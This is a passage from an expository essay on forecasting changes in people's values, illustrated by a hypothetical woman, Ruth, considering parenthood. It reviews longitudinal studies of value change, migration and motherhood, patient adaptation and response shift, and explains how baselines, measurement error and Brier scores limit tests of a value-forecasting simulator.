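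The study of preferences has the same problem. If Ruth thinks there is a 40% chance that each of five preferences will change, she should expect two of them to change, but her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same. Participants answered on a four-point scale, from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", and Quoidbach and colleagues reduced the answers to "same" or "different" for their main analysis. With the original scale, the standardized effect was 0.06 instead of 0.19, though still statistically significant.

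One of their studies largely avoids the objection. They asked 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person over the last ten years and how much they expected to change over the next ten. Someone who expects to change but doesn't know how can say so. People still expected less change over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered over the last ten. Big Think reports that, given Ellenberg's objection, only this one of the studies makes a like-for-like comparison. But it doesn't measure values, and it still relies on memory.

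### Following the same people

A better test would be to record people's predictions and ask them again later. In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) did this with 155 college students over a year and 203 graduating students over the four months around their graduation. At the start, both groups rated Schwartz's ten values and their own personality traits, and predicted their later ratings. At the end, they gave new ratings and tried to recall the old ones.

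On average across all measures, people predicted slightly less change than they later remembered, as in the earlier studies. But the measured change was much larger than both, exceeding predictions by 0.72 standard deviations and memories by 0.51. This is evidence against the suspicion that people exaggerate how much they have changed, at least over periods of up to a year.

The comparison has two weaknesses. It measures the size of the change in a single best guess, so Ellenberg's objection applies to it too. Measured change also includes ordinary inconsistency. If Ruth wavers between 4 and 5 from week to week, her answers a year apart will often differ by a point even if her values haven't changed. The one measure that didn't fit the general pattern was a ten-item personality questionnaire with a retest reliability of 0.92, while a shorter questionnaire with a reliability of 0.80 did fit.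 So some of the change that people failed to foresee may have been noise. Molouki and colleagues don't report a retest reliability for their values questionnaire.

They also looked at the direction of change, which avoids both problems. If people expect to move up as often as down, their predictions should average out to no change, and so should their later answers. Random inconsistency should largely cancel out too. People expected to improve in general, and they overestimated the increases in their traits and values by 0.22 standard deviations. Their recollections showed no such bias on average.

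This effect is small and hard to interpret for values. Molouki and colleagues counted an increase in any value except conformity as an improvement, because people in a separate survey said such an increase would please them. But in Schwartz's theory, values compete with each other. If Ruth expects to rate all ten values one point higher in a year, she may expect to become a better person, but she isn't predicting any change in her priorities.

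### From feelings to values

People tend to overestimate how much an event will affect their happiness, but they may underestimate how much they themselves will change. The second mistake could help cause the first. If Ruth doesn't foresee that she will care less about free evenings, she will expect to go on missing them as much as she would now. The voters who warmed to Bush may have been another example.

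But the impact bias can arise without any mistake about values. Ruth might know exactly how much she will value her independence and still overestimate her unhappiness, because she forgets how much of her time will go to work, friends and the child. A values questionnaire also brings the subject to mind, as Levine's question about Obama did, and people forecast their answers to that question well. So the fact that people misjudge their later happiness doesn't show that they misjudge their later values by as much.

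These studies also don't establish that people forecast their values well. Students in 2008 already knew what an election was like, whereas Ruth has never been a parent. None of the studies asked people to predict their values after a first child and then followed them to check the predictions. The predictors in Quoidbach's study imagined ten unspecified years, and Molouki's study followed participants for a year at most.

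To find out, researchers would have to ask women like Ruth, before the birth, how likely they think they are to give each possible rating later. They could then check whether a simulator's forecasts were better than the women's. Asking for probabilities would let a woman say that she expects to change even if she doesn't know how. Ellenberg's argument implies that the carry-forward baseline, which repeats a person's earlier answers, can be a good guess even about someone who is sure to change. If a simulator could predict that Ruth's rating for tradition would change, but not in which direction, it could give no better single forecast than her present 3.

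## Whether experiences change people's values, and by how much

The more Ruth's values change over five years, perhaps because she becomes a parent, the easier it will be to make a better forecast than one that repeats her present answers. Researchers measure how much values change by giving people the same questionnaire before and after a period of their lives.

Studies mostly find small changes in people's values. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (2019), a review of 19 publications covering 25 adult samples, concludes that people largely keep their rank on each value relative to other people, even through potentially life-changing transitions. When values do change, the changes rarely match what theory predicts or what comparisons of different people at a single time would suggest.

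### More events, more change

The four studies in which Bardi and colleagues found compatible values changing together, published in 2009, covered quite different people and periods.

| Sample | Interval | Questionnaire | Significant average changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 811 high school students in and near Germany, average age 15 | 9 months | Ratings of how much 40 described people are "like you" | Power, achievement and self-direction up; benevolence and universalism down |
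| 129 first-year students in Britain | 1 year | Ratings of 56 values as guiding principles | Power up; benevolence down |
| 119 first-year students in Britain | 3 months | Same as above | Power and universalism up |
| 135 Australian adults aged 18 to 67 | 2 years | Choices of the most and least important values in a set | Hedonism up |

These average changes were small. The test statistics imply that they ranged from 0.07 to 0.23 times the standard deviation of the changes across people. None of the studies had a comparison group whose lives stayed the same, so the teenagers may have come to value benevolence less because of the school year, because they were nine months older, or because of something in the news.

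In the three student samples, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings. The resulting scores measure how much the person values something relative to everything else on the questionnaire, so if one score rises, others have to fall. Bardi and colleagues point out that this doesn't force the falls to occur on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle, where they tended to find them. Anyone comparing a simulator with these data has to adjust its answers the same way.

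Only the Australian study measured what had happened to people. At the end of the two years, participants marked which of 33 life-changing events they had been through. Each event was assigned points, from 20 for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. People with more points tended to have changed their values more. The correlation was 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in value change. Older people tended to change less, but this correlation was weaker (−0.15).

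A total like this can't show which events change which values, because one bereavement may count for as many points as several smaller upheavals. When Bardi and colleagues examined each value separately, the points predicted the amount of change in only one, tradition, and didn't predict its direction. The researchers suggest that after a shock some people become more devout and others give up their faith. But they tested eleven values, so one result at this level of significance (p = 0.04) could easily be chance. Changes in values could also lead to the events, since someone whose priorities are already shifting may be more likely to quit a job or end a marriage.

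### Recruits, students and migrants

Police officers might value conformity because of their work, or because people who already value conformity join the police. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart in a 2014 article, *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*. For each of three transitions, they worked out which values would suit the new setting. If newcomers already held those values more strongly than a comparison group did, that was evidence of self-selection. If the newcomers' values then moved further in the same direction, that was evidence of socialization, meaning that they had adopted the setting's values.

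In the police study, 39 recruits in England rated their values in the second week of training and again nine months later, after they had spent time on duty with experienced officers. The comparison group was 912 British people of similar ages from the European Social Survey. In their second week, the recruits already valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, than the comparison group. None of these values changed significantly over the nine months.

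That looks like self-selection without socialization, but the study could easily have missed a modest change. The researchers calculated that 34 recruits would give them an 80% chance of detecting a change of half a standard deviation. For the same chance of detecting a change of 0.3 standard deviations, they would have needed about 90. The two groups also filled in different questionnaires, which makes the initial comparison less exact.

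The student study had a better comparison because it followed students of about the same age on two different courses. The researchers questioned 131 psychology students and 65 business students at the start of their first, second and third years. At the start of the study, the psychology students valued benevolence and universalism more than the business students did, and valued power less. These differences did not change significantly over the two years.

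The researchers also surveyed 107 prospective students, 8 to 11 months before their courses were due to begin, to check whether the new students had adopted the values of their course within weeks. They found the same differences. On a nine-point scale, prospective psychology students rated power 1.29 points lower than prospective business students.

Psychology students who were considering a career in management by their third year tended to have come to value power more. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the career plan caused this change or resulted from it.

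The migration study found the most evidence of socialization. Polish migrants completed a questionnaire within three months of arriving in Britain and again nine and 18 months later. Of these migrants, 151 stayed in Britain and completed all three questionnaires. Eight values differed in average importance between Poland and Britain, and the new arrivals already differed from people in Poland in the British direction on six of them. Over the next 18 months, an index of the overall difference between the migrants and British respondents fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

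The individual values fit this account less well. Of the values tested separately, only self-direction and power changed significantly. The migrants' average score for self-direction rose from 0.41, close to the British average of 0.48, to 0.66, well above it. Their score for power rose from −1.39 to −1.08, which brought them closer to the British average of −0.93, but also closer to the average of −0.67 in Poland, the country they had left. Perhaps people who have just moved abroad care unusually little about power and return to normal as they settle in.

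The analysis also excluded 40 people who had returned to Poland before the last questionnaire. If people who disliked British life were more likely to leave, excluding them would make socialization look stronger than it was.

Bardi and colleagues suggest that values change mainly when many parts of life change at once. A police officer who prizes independence can still pursue it through hobbies, but a migrant has a new job, new acquaintances, a new language and a new culture. If this is right, parenthood might change Ruth's values more than a new job would, because it would also take up the evenings she could otherwise spend as she liked. But so far the idea depends on comparing three studies that also differed in size, length and questionnaire.

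### Before the move

The Polish migrants first answered after they had arrived, so the study could not show how much they had changed while preparing to leave. *Value Adaptation Among Intra-European Migrants* (Rudnev, 2014) leaves even more room for doubt because it compared migrants' values at a single time with those common in their countries of birth and residence. Treating the new country's influence as a change in the migrants requires assuming that they did not choose that country for its values, but the Polish study gives some reason to think that migrants do.

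Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo (2011) measured the values of Ingrian Finns, people of Finnish descent whose families had lived in Russia for generations, before and after they moved to Finland. According to the abstract on the University of Helsinki's *Inpres project* page, 145 migrants completed the same questionnaire both times, about 19 months apart. On average, universalism and security became more important to them, and power and achievement became less important.

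This fall in the importance of power is the opposite of what happened to the Polish migrants, so a simulator can't rely on a general rule about how migration affects values. The difference may be due to the countries, the people who moved, or the Polish study starting after the move. Both studies could be right if moving abroad first lowers the importance of power and settling in then raises it.

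The migrants' increased concern for security is a further reason to distinguish socialization from other kinds of value change. Bardi and colleagues note that security is not especially important to people in Finland, so the migrants were not simply adopting Finnish values. They may have come to value security more because they felt less secure.

Even this study may have begun too late to capture the migrants' original values. The project's researchers write elsewhere that they collected the pre-migration data at Finnish language courses, which were part of an immigration training program. People taking such a course already expect to move and may have started to adjust.

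### What an average can hide

The police recruits' average score for security did not change significantly, but the correlation between their earlier and later scores was only 0.12. In samples without major life changes, correlations are typically around 0.60 even over two years. Bardi and colleagues suggest that police work affects security in two ways, because officers protect public safety but endanger their own. Some recruits may therefore have come to value security more and others less, which could leave the average about the same. With only 39 recruits, though, chance could account for part of the low correlation.

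The Ingrian Finns' average values did change, but the averages described individuals poorly. The pattern of changes in one migrant's values typically shared only 2% of its variance with the pattern in another's (a correlation of about 0.14), so one migrant's changes were almost no help in predicting another's.

A little algebra shows how much a simulator could gain by learning the average change. Let *m* be the average change in a value and *s* the standard deviation of individual changes. The carry-forward baseline predicts no change, so its average squared error is m² + s². A forecaster who knew the average change exactly, and added it to everyone's earlier score, would still have an average squared error of s². The share of the error removed is therefore

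m² / (m² + s²)

For the Polish migrants, the reported test statistics imply that *m* was about 0.25 times *s* for self-direction and 0.41 times *s* for power. Knowing the average change would have removed about 6% of the squared error for self-direction and 14% for power. Part of the remaining error comes from people answering inconsistently, which no simulator could predict. The rest comes from differences in how individuals changed. A simulator would have to predict some of those differences to give Ruth much more information than her present answers do.

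The simulation forecasts that Ruth's score for independence will fall by three points, from 5 to 2, which also looks large next to these averages. The Polish migrants' average for self-direction rose by a quarter of a point. An individual can change far more than the average person, so the forecast could be right, but a simulator that made forecasts like this for most people would probably do worse than the carry-forward baseline.

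### Becoming a mother

Lönnqvist and colleagues also studied new parents in a 2018 article. *Exploring the roles of human values and self‐discrepancies in postnatal depression* (2023) summarizes their result: mothers placed more importance on conservation values after the birth of a child, and fathers did not. Conservation is Schwartz's name for the group of values that contains security, tradition and conformity. A rise in the whole group need not mean that all three rose, but it fits the idea that mothers move toward security and tradition.

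Comparing mothers with fathers rules out some explanations. For example, a recession that made all new parents anxious would probably have affected fathers too. But fathers have also had a child, so the comparison can't show how the mothers' values would have changed without one.

In *Stability and change in major life goals during the transition to parenthood*, Caroline Wehner and her colleagues twice questioned 248 parents and 294 childless people in relationships. They asked about six life goals rather than Schwartz's values: achievement, power, variation, affiliation, altruism and intimacy. They found little evidence that the average importance of any goal changed. The ranking of people on each goal and the ranking of goals within each person were both highly stable.

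The differences between the groups were more noticeable. Women without children tended to care more about variation and achievement than mothers did. According to PsyPost's *Mothers are less likely to endorse status-related life goals*, future mothers already cared less about improving their status before their first child was born.

What looks like self-selection may be change that had already happened, because the researchers first questioned the expectant parents about six weeks before the due date. By then, a woman has had months of pregnancy, and perhaps years of planning, in which to reconsider her career. If Ruth's ambitions faded during that time, the researchers would count her as someone who had never been very ambitious. *Value Change and Well-Being During Pregnancy and Postpartum, In First-Time Mothers* (McHugh, 2016) has the same problem, as does any study that first questions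 women during pregnancy.

*The valued child* (Moors, 2021) provides better evidence of self-selection. In data from a German study that questioned the same women repeatedly, young women who valued autonomy and economic independence, and who did not identify with traditional family values, were less likely than other women to become pregnant or give birth.

Ruth resembles those women. If they seldom become mothers, any sample of mothers will contain relatively few people like her, and the average change among mothers will mostly reflect women who started with different values. A simulator trained on such a sample might have little data on how parenthood affects women who prize their independence.

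### Events and the passage of time

The broadest collection of results is *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026), a meta-analysis of 35 studies with samples ranging from 36 to 54,931 people. Pop and David last searched for studies in 2024. They found a small overall change of about 0.33 standard deviations, but results varied so much between studies that they caution against treating this as a single general effect.

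They also analyzed some studies in which the only "event" was the passage of time. These showed about as much change as the studies of education, and more than the studies of emigration.

| Group of values | Education | Emigration | Time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence and universalism | 0.31 | Not reported | 0.37 |
| Security, conformity and tradition | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Power, achievement and hedonism | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
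| Self-direction, stimulation and hedonism | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

The studies covered periods of different lengths, and some compared different groups of people instead of following the same ones, so education and emigration may still have an effect. But if values change this much without any particular event, researchers can't assume that an event caused the change that followed it. Pop and David draw the same lesson and recommend that future studies account for time.

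All the figures in the table are positive, which is puzzling because benevolence and universalism lie opposite power and achievement on Schwartz's circle, and opposing values should not usually rise together. Pop and David did not predict a direction of change, and their figures probably measure how much values changed in either direction. In that case, random fluctuation would also push the figures above zero, which could explain part of the change they attribute to time.

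War and terrorist attacks had the largest effect, 0.94 standard deviations for security, conformity and tradition. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from only three samples, which mixed children with adults. The effect may also be temporary. Bardi and colleagues describe research in which the importance people gave to security rose after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then returned to its earlier level. A simulator could therefore correctly predict people's answers a month after an attack but not their answers two years later.

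Pop and David also looked for studies of newborns, but their tables contain no result for them. Two of the articles they cite on new parents cover attitudes to gender roles and motherhood rather than the full range of basic values. They cite neither of Lönnqvist's studies, so the meta-analysis doesn't cover all the relevant research.

### Finding out what an event caused

To estimate how parenthood changes women's values, researchers need to know how those women would have changed without a child. They can't observe that, so they have to compare the mothers with similar women who did not have a child. They also need measurements from before the future mothers were expecting a baby. The following averages for self-direction are invented.

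| | Three years before the birth | Late pregnancy | Child aged five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who became mothers | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Similar women who did not | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

The mothers' average fell by 0.6 over the whole period. But the other women's average fell by 0.3, perhaps because of age or a change in the economy, so parenthood accounts for only the remaining 0.3:

(4.0 − 4.6) − (4.3 − 4.6) = −0.3

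If the researchers had begun in late pregnancy, they would have found a fall of 0.3 among the mothers and 0.2 among the other women. They would have estimated the effect of parenthood at only 0.1, because they would have missed the change that came with expecting a child.

Stavrova, Reitz and Evans made a comparison of this kind, but for trust rather than basic values. Using surveys that followed adults for up to 12 years, they compared first-time parents with childless people chosen by propensity score matching. In this method, researchers estimate from earlier information how likely each person was to have a child, then match parents with childless people who had been about equally likely to have one. They also modeled how trust changed around the birth. They found that parents gradually became more trusting after a birth, although laboratory research had linked parenthood with distrust.

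Researchers can match women only on characteristics they have measured. Two women may have the same age, income and marital status but differ in how much they want a child. If that desire also affects how their values develop, the comparison will be misleading. Researchers studying values should therefore match women on their earlier values and, if possible, on how much they want children.

Long-running surveys make it easier to account for changes that people undergo in anticipation of parenthood, because they begin before anyone knows which participants will become parents. Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley, in *Does having children increase environmental concern?*, used seven waves of a New Zealand survey to look for changes before and after a birth. They found no change in environmental attitudes, although they call parenthood a transformative experience. Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2025),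 in *Life events and personality trait change*, studied personality traits using seven long-running surveys covering 196,256 participants, partly because earlier research had not controlled well for other differences between people.

None of this is needed to check the simulation's 2, which is a forecast of Ruth's answer when her child is five. Growing older, changing jobs or living through a recession might all affect her answer, and the forecast should allow for them. Researchers need a comparison group if the simulator also forecasts Ruth's values without a child and she treats the difference as the effect of parenthood. They could check such differences only on average, across many women.

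### Experiences without a before

Pop and David's studies covered education, emigration, war, terrorist attacks, having a newborn, starting work, economic crises, political change and deliberate attempts to alter people's values. Philosophers call some of these experiences transformative. The studies did not cover others that philosophers discuss, including religious conversion, becoming disabled, and losing or gaining hearing. They also did not cover retirement, although it changes how people spend most of their days.

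Studies of these experiences may still exist. Pop and David searched for general terms such as "life event" and "value change", so they might have missed an article that mentioned only cochlear implants. They also excluded studies that measured values only once, which is how researchers are likely to study an unexpected experience. A long-running survey might include people who later became disabled, but it would have to be very large to include enough of them.

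Researchers cannot collect before-and-after data for some of the cases philosophers discuss most. An adult about to receive a cochlear implant can fill in a questionnaire first, but Stevie is a baby when his parents decide, so he has no considered priorities to record. Researchers could compare the values of deaf adults with those of adults who received implants as babies, but the two groups would also have grown up with parents who made different choices.

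## Whether later reports can serve as a benchmark

Ruth could care about her independence as much as before and still circle a different number on a questionnaire, because she was in an odd mood or had come to understand the question differently. Studies of value change treat such answers as a record of what people value, so anyone who scores a simulation against them needs to know how large these errors are. Most of the relevant research is in medicine, where patients and healthy people have long disagreed about how bad illnesses are to live with. In 1978, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39.

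### Moods on dialysis

Most people on hemodialysis spend about three hours, three times a week, attached to a machine that filters their blood, and must follow a strict diet. Healthy people think this would make them miserable. They may be wrong, or patients may be exaggerating how well they feel, perhaps to reassure their families.

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, 2005) tried to settle this by recording moods as they happened. They gave handheld computers to 49 hemodialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, race, sex and education. For a week, the devices beeped at random times throughout the day, and participants rated how they had felt just before each beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

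As Coleman reports, the patients' moods were close to the healthy people's and much better than healthy people predicted. The small difference between the groups could easily be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest gap. The patients rated the same description of life on dialysis that the healthy people read at 0.63, close to the 0.61 they gave their own typical week. An unfair description therefore doesn't explain the healthy people's pessimism.

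At the end of the week, participants also recalled how they had felt during it. The patients' recollections averaged 0.70, the same as their reports at the time, but the healthy people's recollections averaged 0.60, compared with 0.83 at the time. If the researchers had relied on memory, the patients would have seemed slightly happier than the healthy people.

One remaining worry is that patients and healthy people use the words differently, so that a feeling a patient calls "very pleasant" might be only "slightly pleasant" to someone in good health. Riis and colleagues doubt this but can't exclude it. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a way to check. Before rating life with diabetes or emphysema, people with and without these diseases rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia.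 If illness had made the patients more generous with high numbers, they should have rated the other circumstances higher too, but they did not. Patients also ranked their own disease as less bad relative to the other circumstances than people without it did, which a general shift in how they used the numbers can't explain.

In another study that Loewenstein and Ubel describe, researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Half believed the call came from the clinic that treated them, and half thought it was a general university survey. Both groups reported the same satisfaction on average, so the patients did not seem to be exaggerating their satisfaction for their doctors.

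These checks make it more likely that the dialysis patients really had adapted. But people with a condition don't always rate it more favorably than outsiders do. *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* (Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues, 2005) found that pain patients rated pain as worse than other people did. *It must be awful for them* (2006) suggests that patients may also see a bigger difference between mild and severe forms of a condition. If so, neither group is simply too positive or too negative. Researchers therefore can't correct for experience by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

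### Current and former patients

After a colostomy, waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen and collects in a bag. Surgeons can reverse some colostomies, so some people have lived both with and without one.

Researchers often use the time trade-off to measure how much people mind a condition. They ask people to imagine having ten years to live with the condition and to say how much of that time they would give up to spend the rest in normal health. According to Loewenstein and Ubel, the median colostomy patient would give up 18 of the 120 months. This gives a utility of 0.85 (102 divided by 120), where 1 means giving up no time.

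The colostomy patients had moods similar to those of people without colostomies, yet would give up 15% of their remaining lives to be rid of the bag. Many dialysis patients would give up more than half. A simulator could therefore predict a patient's daily moods perfectly and still be wrong about how much of her life she would give up to change her situation.

Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, compared the utilities that current patients, former patients and the public gave to life with a colostomy. They surveyed 195 patients by mail, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed, and 567 members of the public online. The former patients gave much lower utilities than the current patients, and their answers were similar to the public's.

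Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients were not remembering their experience accurately, but relying on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected their lives. That would favor the current patients as a benchmark, since they don't have to remember what it is like. But former patients have also lived in normal health since the colostomy, and may compare the two lives better than someone still coping with one of them. A current patient's contentment may also reflect adaptation to limited options.

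*Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) gives another reason to hesitate before blaming memory. The study followed people for six months after a colostomy or a similar operation. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.06 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale among those with a permanent opening, but fell from 4.44 to 3.95 among those with a reversible one. The researchers suspect that hoping for a reversal stopped people from coming to terms with their situation.

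The former patients in the earlier survey had all had reversible colostomies, and they may have correctly remembered a worse experience than many of the current patients were having. The survey compared different people at a single time, so it can't distinguish poor memory from a worse experience. The later study is also weak evidence, because only 33 people provided usable ratings at both the beginning and the end.

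Ruth's later selves could disagree in the same way. At thirty-eight, with a child of five, she might rate her independence at 3. At sixty, after her child has left home, she might say that independence had mattered a great deal to her in those years and that she had been too busy to notice. If the simulation forecast the answer she would give when her child is five, the benchmark is the answer she gives then. Her opinion at sixty can only test a forecast about Ruth at sixty. This rule is enough for scoring a simulator, but Ruth can't use it to decide which later self to listen to when she chooses whether to have a child. For that choice, she would be better off seeing both forecasts than an average of them.

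### When the question changes its meaning

A person's answers can also change because she understands the question or the scale differently, which researchers call response shift. According to *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer*, the idea comes from educational research in the 1970s. Researchers who compare students' ratings of themselves from before and after a course assume the students used the same standard both times, but the course may have changed their standard.

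*Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three processes. One is recalibration, in which a person's internal standard changes. Before the birth, Ruth might call independence "very important" because she resents losing even one evening. Once she has lost most of them, she might reserve those words for people who would leave their families to be free. Another is reconceptualization, in which she redefines the thing she is rating. "Making your own decisions" might once have meant choosing her working hours, and later mean raising her child without her mother-in-law's instructions, so she could answer 5 both times while rating different things.

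The remaining process is reprioritization, a change in the person's values. Health researchers count it as a response shift because they want to measure quality of life, and a patient who starts to care less about sport may report a better life without being any healthier. In a test of simulated values, though, reprioritization is what the simulator should predict. Researchers who use a method from medicine to remove every kind of response shift could remove the result they are looking for.

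The usual way to look for recalibration is the then-test. At the later date, people answer the questionnaire as they feel now, and then answer it again as they now think they were at the start. Both answers should reflect the same standard. Suppose Ruth gave 5 before the birth and gives 3 afterwards, but now thinks that her earlier self was really a 4:

recalibration = 5 − 4 = 1 point

corrected change = 3 − 4 = −1 point

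Ruth's raw answers fall by two points, and according to the then-test, half of that fall comes from a change in how she uses the scale.

This works only if she remembers her earlier self accurately. The students in Molouki's study remembered less change than their questionnaires had recorded. If Ruth does the same, she will give her earlier self a 4 only because that is closer to her present 3. Memory can also exaggerate change. In a study that Coleman describes, kidney transplant patients remembered their quality of life before the operation as much lower than they had rated it at the time. The then-test gives the same result whether they had learned what good health felt like and were right to revise their ratings, or had assumed that such a serious operation must have made a big difference.

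Sébille and colleagues list further explanations, including a wish to justify one's efforts or to give a socially acceptable answer. A mother might exaggerate how free-spirited she used to be because it makes her sacrifice look larger. The method also compares group averages, so it may find no shift if half the mothers have become stricter with the scale and half more lenient.

The response shifts that researchers have found are modest but not negligible. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, of which 130 found at least one response shift. However, the studies tested for 4,868 separate effects and detected only 793. In studies that used the then-test, the median effect was 0.22 standard deviations.

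That would be a serious error in research on values. The Polish migrants' self-direction scores rose by about 0.25 standard deviations, so a response shift of ordinary size could produce most of a change that size or hide it. The figures for response shift come from health questionnaires, though, and measures of Schwartz's values may not be equally vulnerable.

The underlying difficulty, as *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* points out, is that self-reports have no external standard of known accuracy. We have no equivalent of a standard weight for checking how much Ruth values her independence. Researchers can still reduce their reliance on her memory. Before the birth, she could write down what she takes the question to mean and give examples of a 2 and a 5. Five years later, she could rate the same examples again. If she now rates her example of a 5 as a 4, she is probably using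 the scale differently.

### How consistent people are

Researchers use retest reliability to estimate how much people's answers vary when nothing has changed. It is usually the correlation between people's answers on two occasions a short time apart. If the interval is too short, people may repeat the answers they remember. If it is too long, they may really have changed.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) takes one of its human benchmarks from people who answered political questions twice, ten days apart. For another survey, the repeat answers came two years later. The paper treats the correlations between first and repeat answers as a lower bound on how reliable people are, since some people's views may have changed in between. It also measures how consistently simulated people answer, which is a separate problem.

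Retest reliability detects only errors that vary from one occasion to the next. If Ruth is exhausted every time a researcher calls, she may give the same distorted answer each time and look perfectly reliable.

### High scores without foresight

A worked example shows how much this inconsistency limits any test of a simulator. Suppose that many women answer a questionnaire before having a child and again five years later. Their present values differ from one another with a standard deviation of 1. Each woman's values then change by an amount that is unrelated to where she started, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. Each questionnaire adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If *P* is a woman's present value, *C* the change in it, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ the two errors, then

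earlier answer = *P* + *E*₁

later answer = *P* + *C* + *E*₂

Variances, which are squared standard deviations, add when the components are independent. The earlier answers therefore have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the later ones 1 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 1.34. The correlation between two sets of scores is their shared variance divided by the square root of the product of their total variances.

If the women answered twice within a few days, the two sets of answers would share only *P*, which has a variance of 1. The retest reliability is therefore

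1 / 1.25 = 0.80

The earlier and later answers also share only *P*, so the carry-forward baseline's correlation with the later answers is

1 / √(1.25 × 1.34) ≈ 0.77

Now imagine a perfect simulator that knows each woman's later value, *P* + *C*, exactly. It still can't predict the error in her later answer, so its correlation with the answers is

√(1.09 / 1.34) ≈ 0.90

No simulator could be expected to do better than 0.90, and the baseline already reaches 0.77 without any knowledge of parenthood.

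To isolate the simulator's skill at predicting change, researchers could subtract each woman's earlier answer from her later one. This measured change is *C* + *E*₂ − *E*₁, which has a variance of 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.59. Only 0.09 of that is real change. Even if the simulator knew every woman's real change exactly, its correlation with measured change would be only

√(0.09 / 0.59) ≈ 0.39

A researcher who expected a good simulator to score close to 1 might reject a perfect one.

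Consider also a program that has interviewed each woman so thoroughly that it knows her present value exactly, but assumes that nobody ever changes.

| Forecaster | Correlation with later answers | Average squared error | Correlation with measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-forward baseline | 0.77 | 0.59 | None, because it predicts no change |
| Knows present values exactly, predicts no change | 0.86 | 0.34 | None, because it predicts no change |
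| Knows later values exactly | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

A program can agree closely with people's later values with no skill at predicting how their values will change. The program that predicts no change scores 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.90. It removes 0.25 of the baseline's squared error, and perfect foresight removes only another 0.09, so almost three-quarters of the possible improvement over the baseline comes from measuring people's present values better.

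Measured change can be partly predicted from the first score alone, because of regression to the mean. A woman who scores unusually high on the first questionnaire probably did so partly by chance, so her next score is likely to be lower even if her values stay the same. A forecaster who knows nothing about parenthood could predict that every high score will fall and every low score will rise, in proportion to its distance from the average. In this example, those predictions would correlate at 0.29 with measured change, not far below the 0.39 for perfect foresight. A simulator therefore has to beat this rule as well as the carry-forward baseline.

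If each woman answered the questionnaire on four separate days at both times, and the researchers averaged her answers at each time, the error variance would fall from 0.25 to about 0.06. A perfect simulator's correlation with measured change would rise from 0.39 to 0.65. But the days would have to be far enough apart for the errors to be independent, because four answers from the same bad week might be little better than one.

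Data from real values research may be less favorable than this example. Bardi and colleagues give about 0.60 as a typical correlation over two years without major life changes, well below the 0.77 here. The lower correlation could reflect more change, more measurement error or both, and researchers can't tell which unless they also ask people again after a short interval.

### Scoring probabilities

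So far the simulators have given a single number for each woman. When a simulator gives probabilities instead, Ruth's outcome alone can't show whether her forecast was good, so researchers have to score many women's forecasts together. Suppose a simulator gives 100 women a 70% chance that their rating for independence will fall and another 100 a 30% chance. If ratings fall for 70 women in the first group and 30 in the second, the simulator is calibrated, meaning events happen as often as it predicts.

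Calibration alone isn't enough. A program that gave all 200 women a 50% chance of a lower rating would also be calibrated, since 100 of them had lower ratings, but Ruth would learn nothing about herself from it. The Brier score reflects both calibration and informativeness. It is the average, over all the women, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the rating fell and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

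For the simulator that gives 70% and 30%, the average is the same in both groups:

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

The program that always gives 50% scores 0.25. A third simulator might sort the women into the same two groups but give probabilities of 95% and 5%. It would score about 0.27, which is worse than the program that uses no information about individuals, because its probabilities are far too extreme when it is wrong.

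The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. If the real probability is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second part doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when *q* equals *p*. If researchers averaged the absolute differences instead of squaring them, a forecaster who believed an outcome was 70% likely would expect a score of 0.42 for saying so and a better score, 0.30, for claiming to be certain. Training or selecting simulators with that rule would encourage false confidence.

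The forecasts also have to allow for errors in people's answers. Even a simulator with a perfect model of what Ruth will value in five years should spread its probabilities over neighboring ratings, because her answer might vary slightly from day to day.

A simulator can be calibrated overall and still give Ruth a misleading forecast. Suppose half of the 100 women with a 70% forecast value their independence highly, as Ruth does. Ratings fall for 45 of those 50 women and for 25 of the others. The total is 70, as predicted, but the right forecast for a woman like Ruth was 90%. Forecasting 90% for women like her and 50% for the others would improve the simulator's Brier score across all 100 from 0.21 to 0.17. Researchers should therefore check calibration separately for groups with different starting values, which requires more participants.

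There is no similar remedy for the lives people don't lead. If the women who would mind motherhood most tend to stay childless, a simulator could be well calibrated for mothers but much too optimistic about how the women who decided against motherhood would have felt about it.

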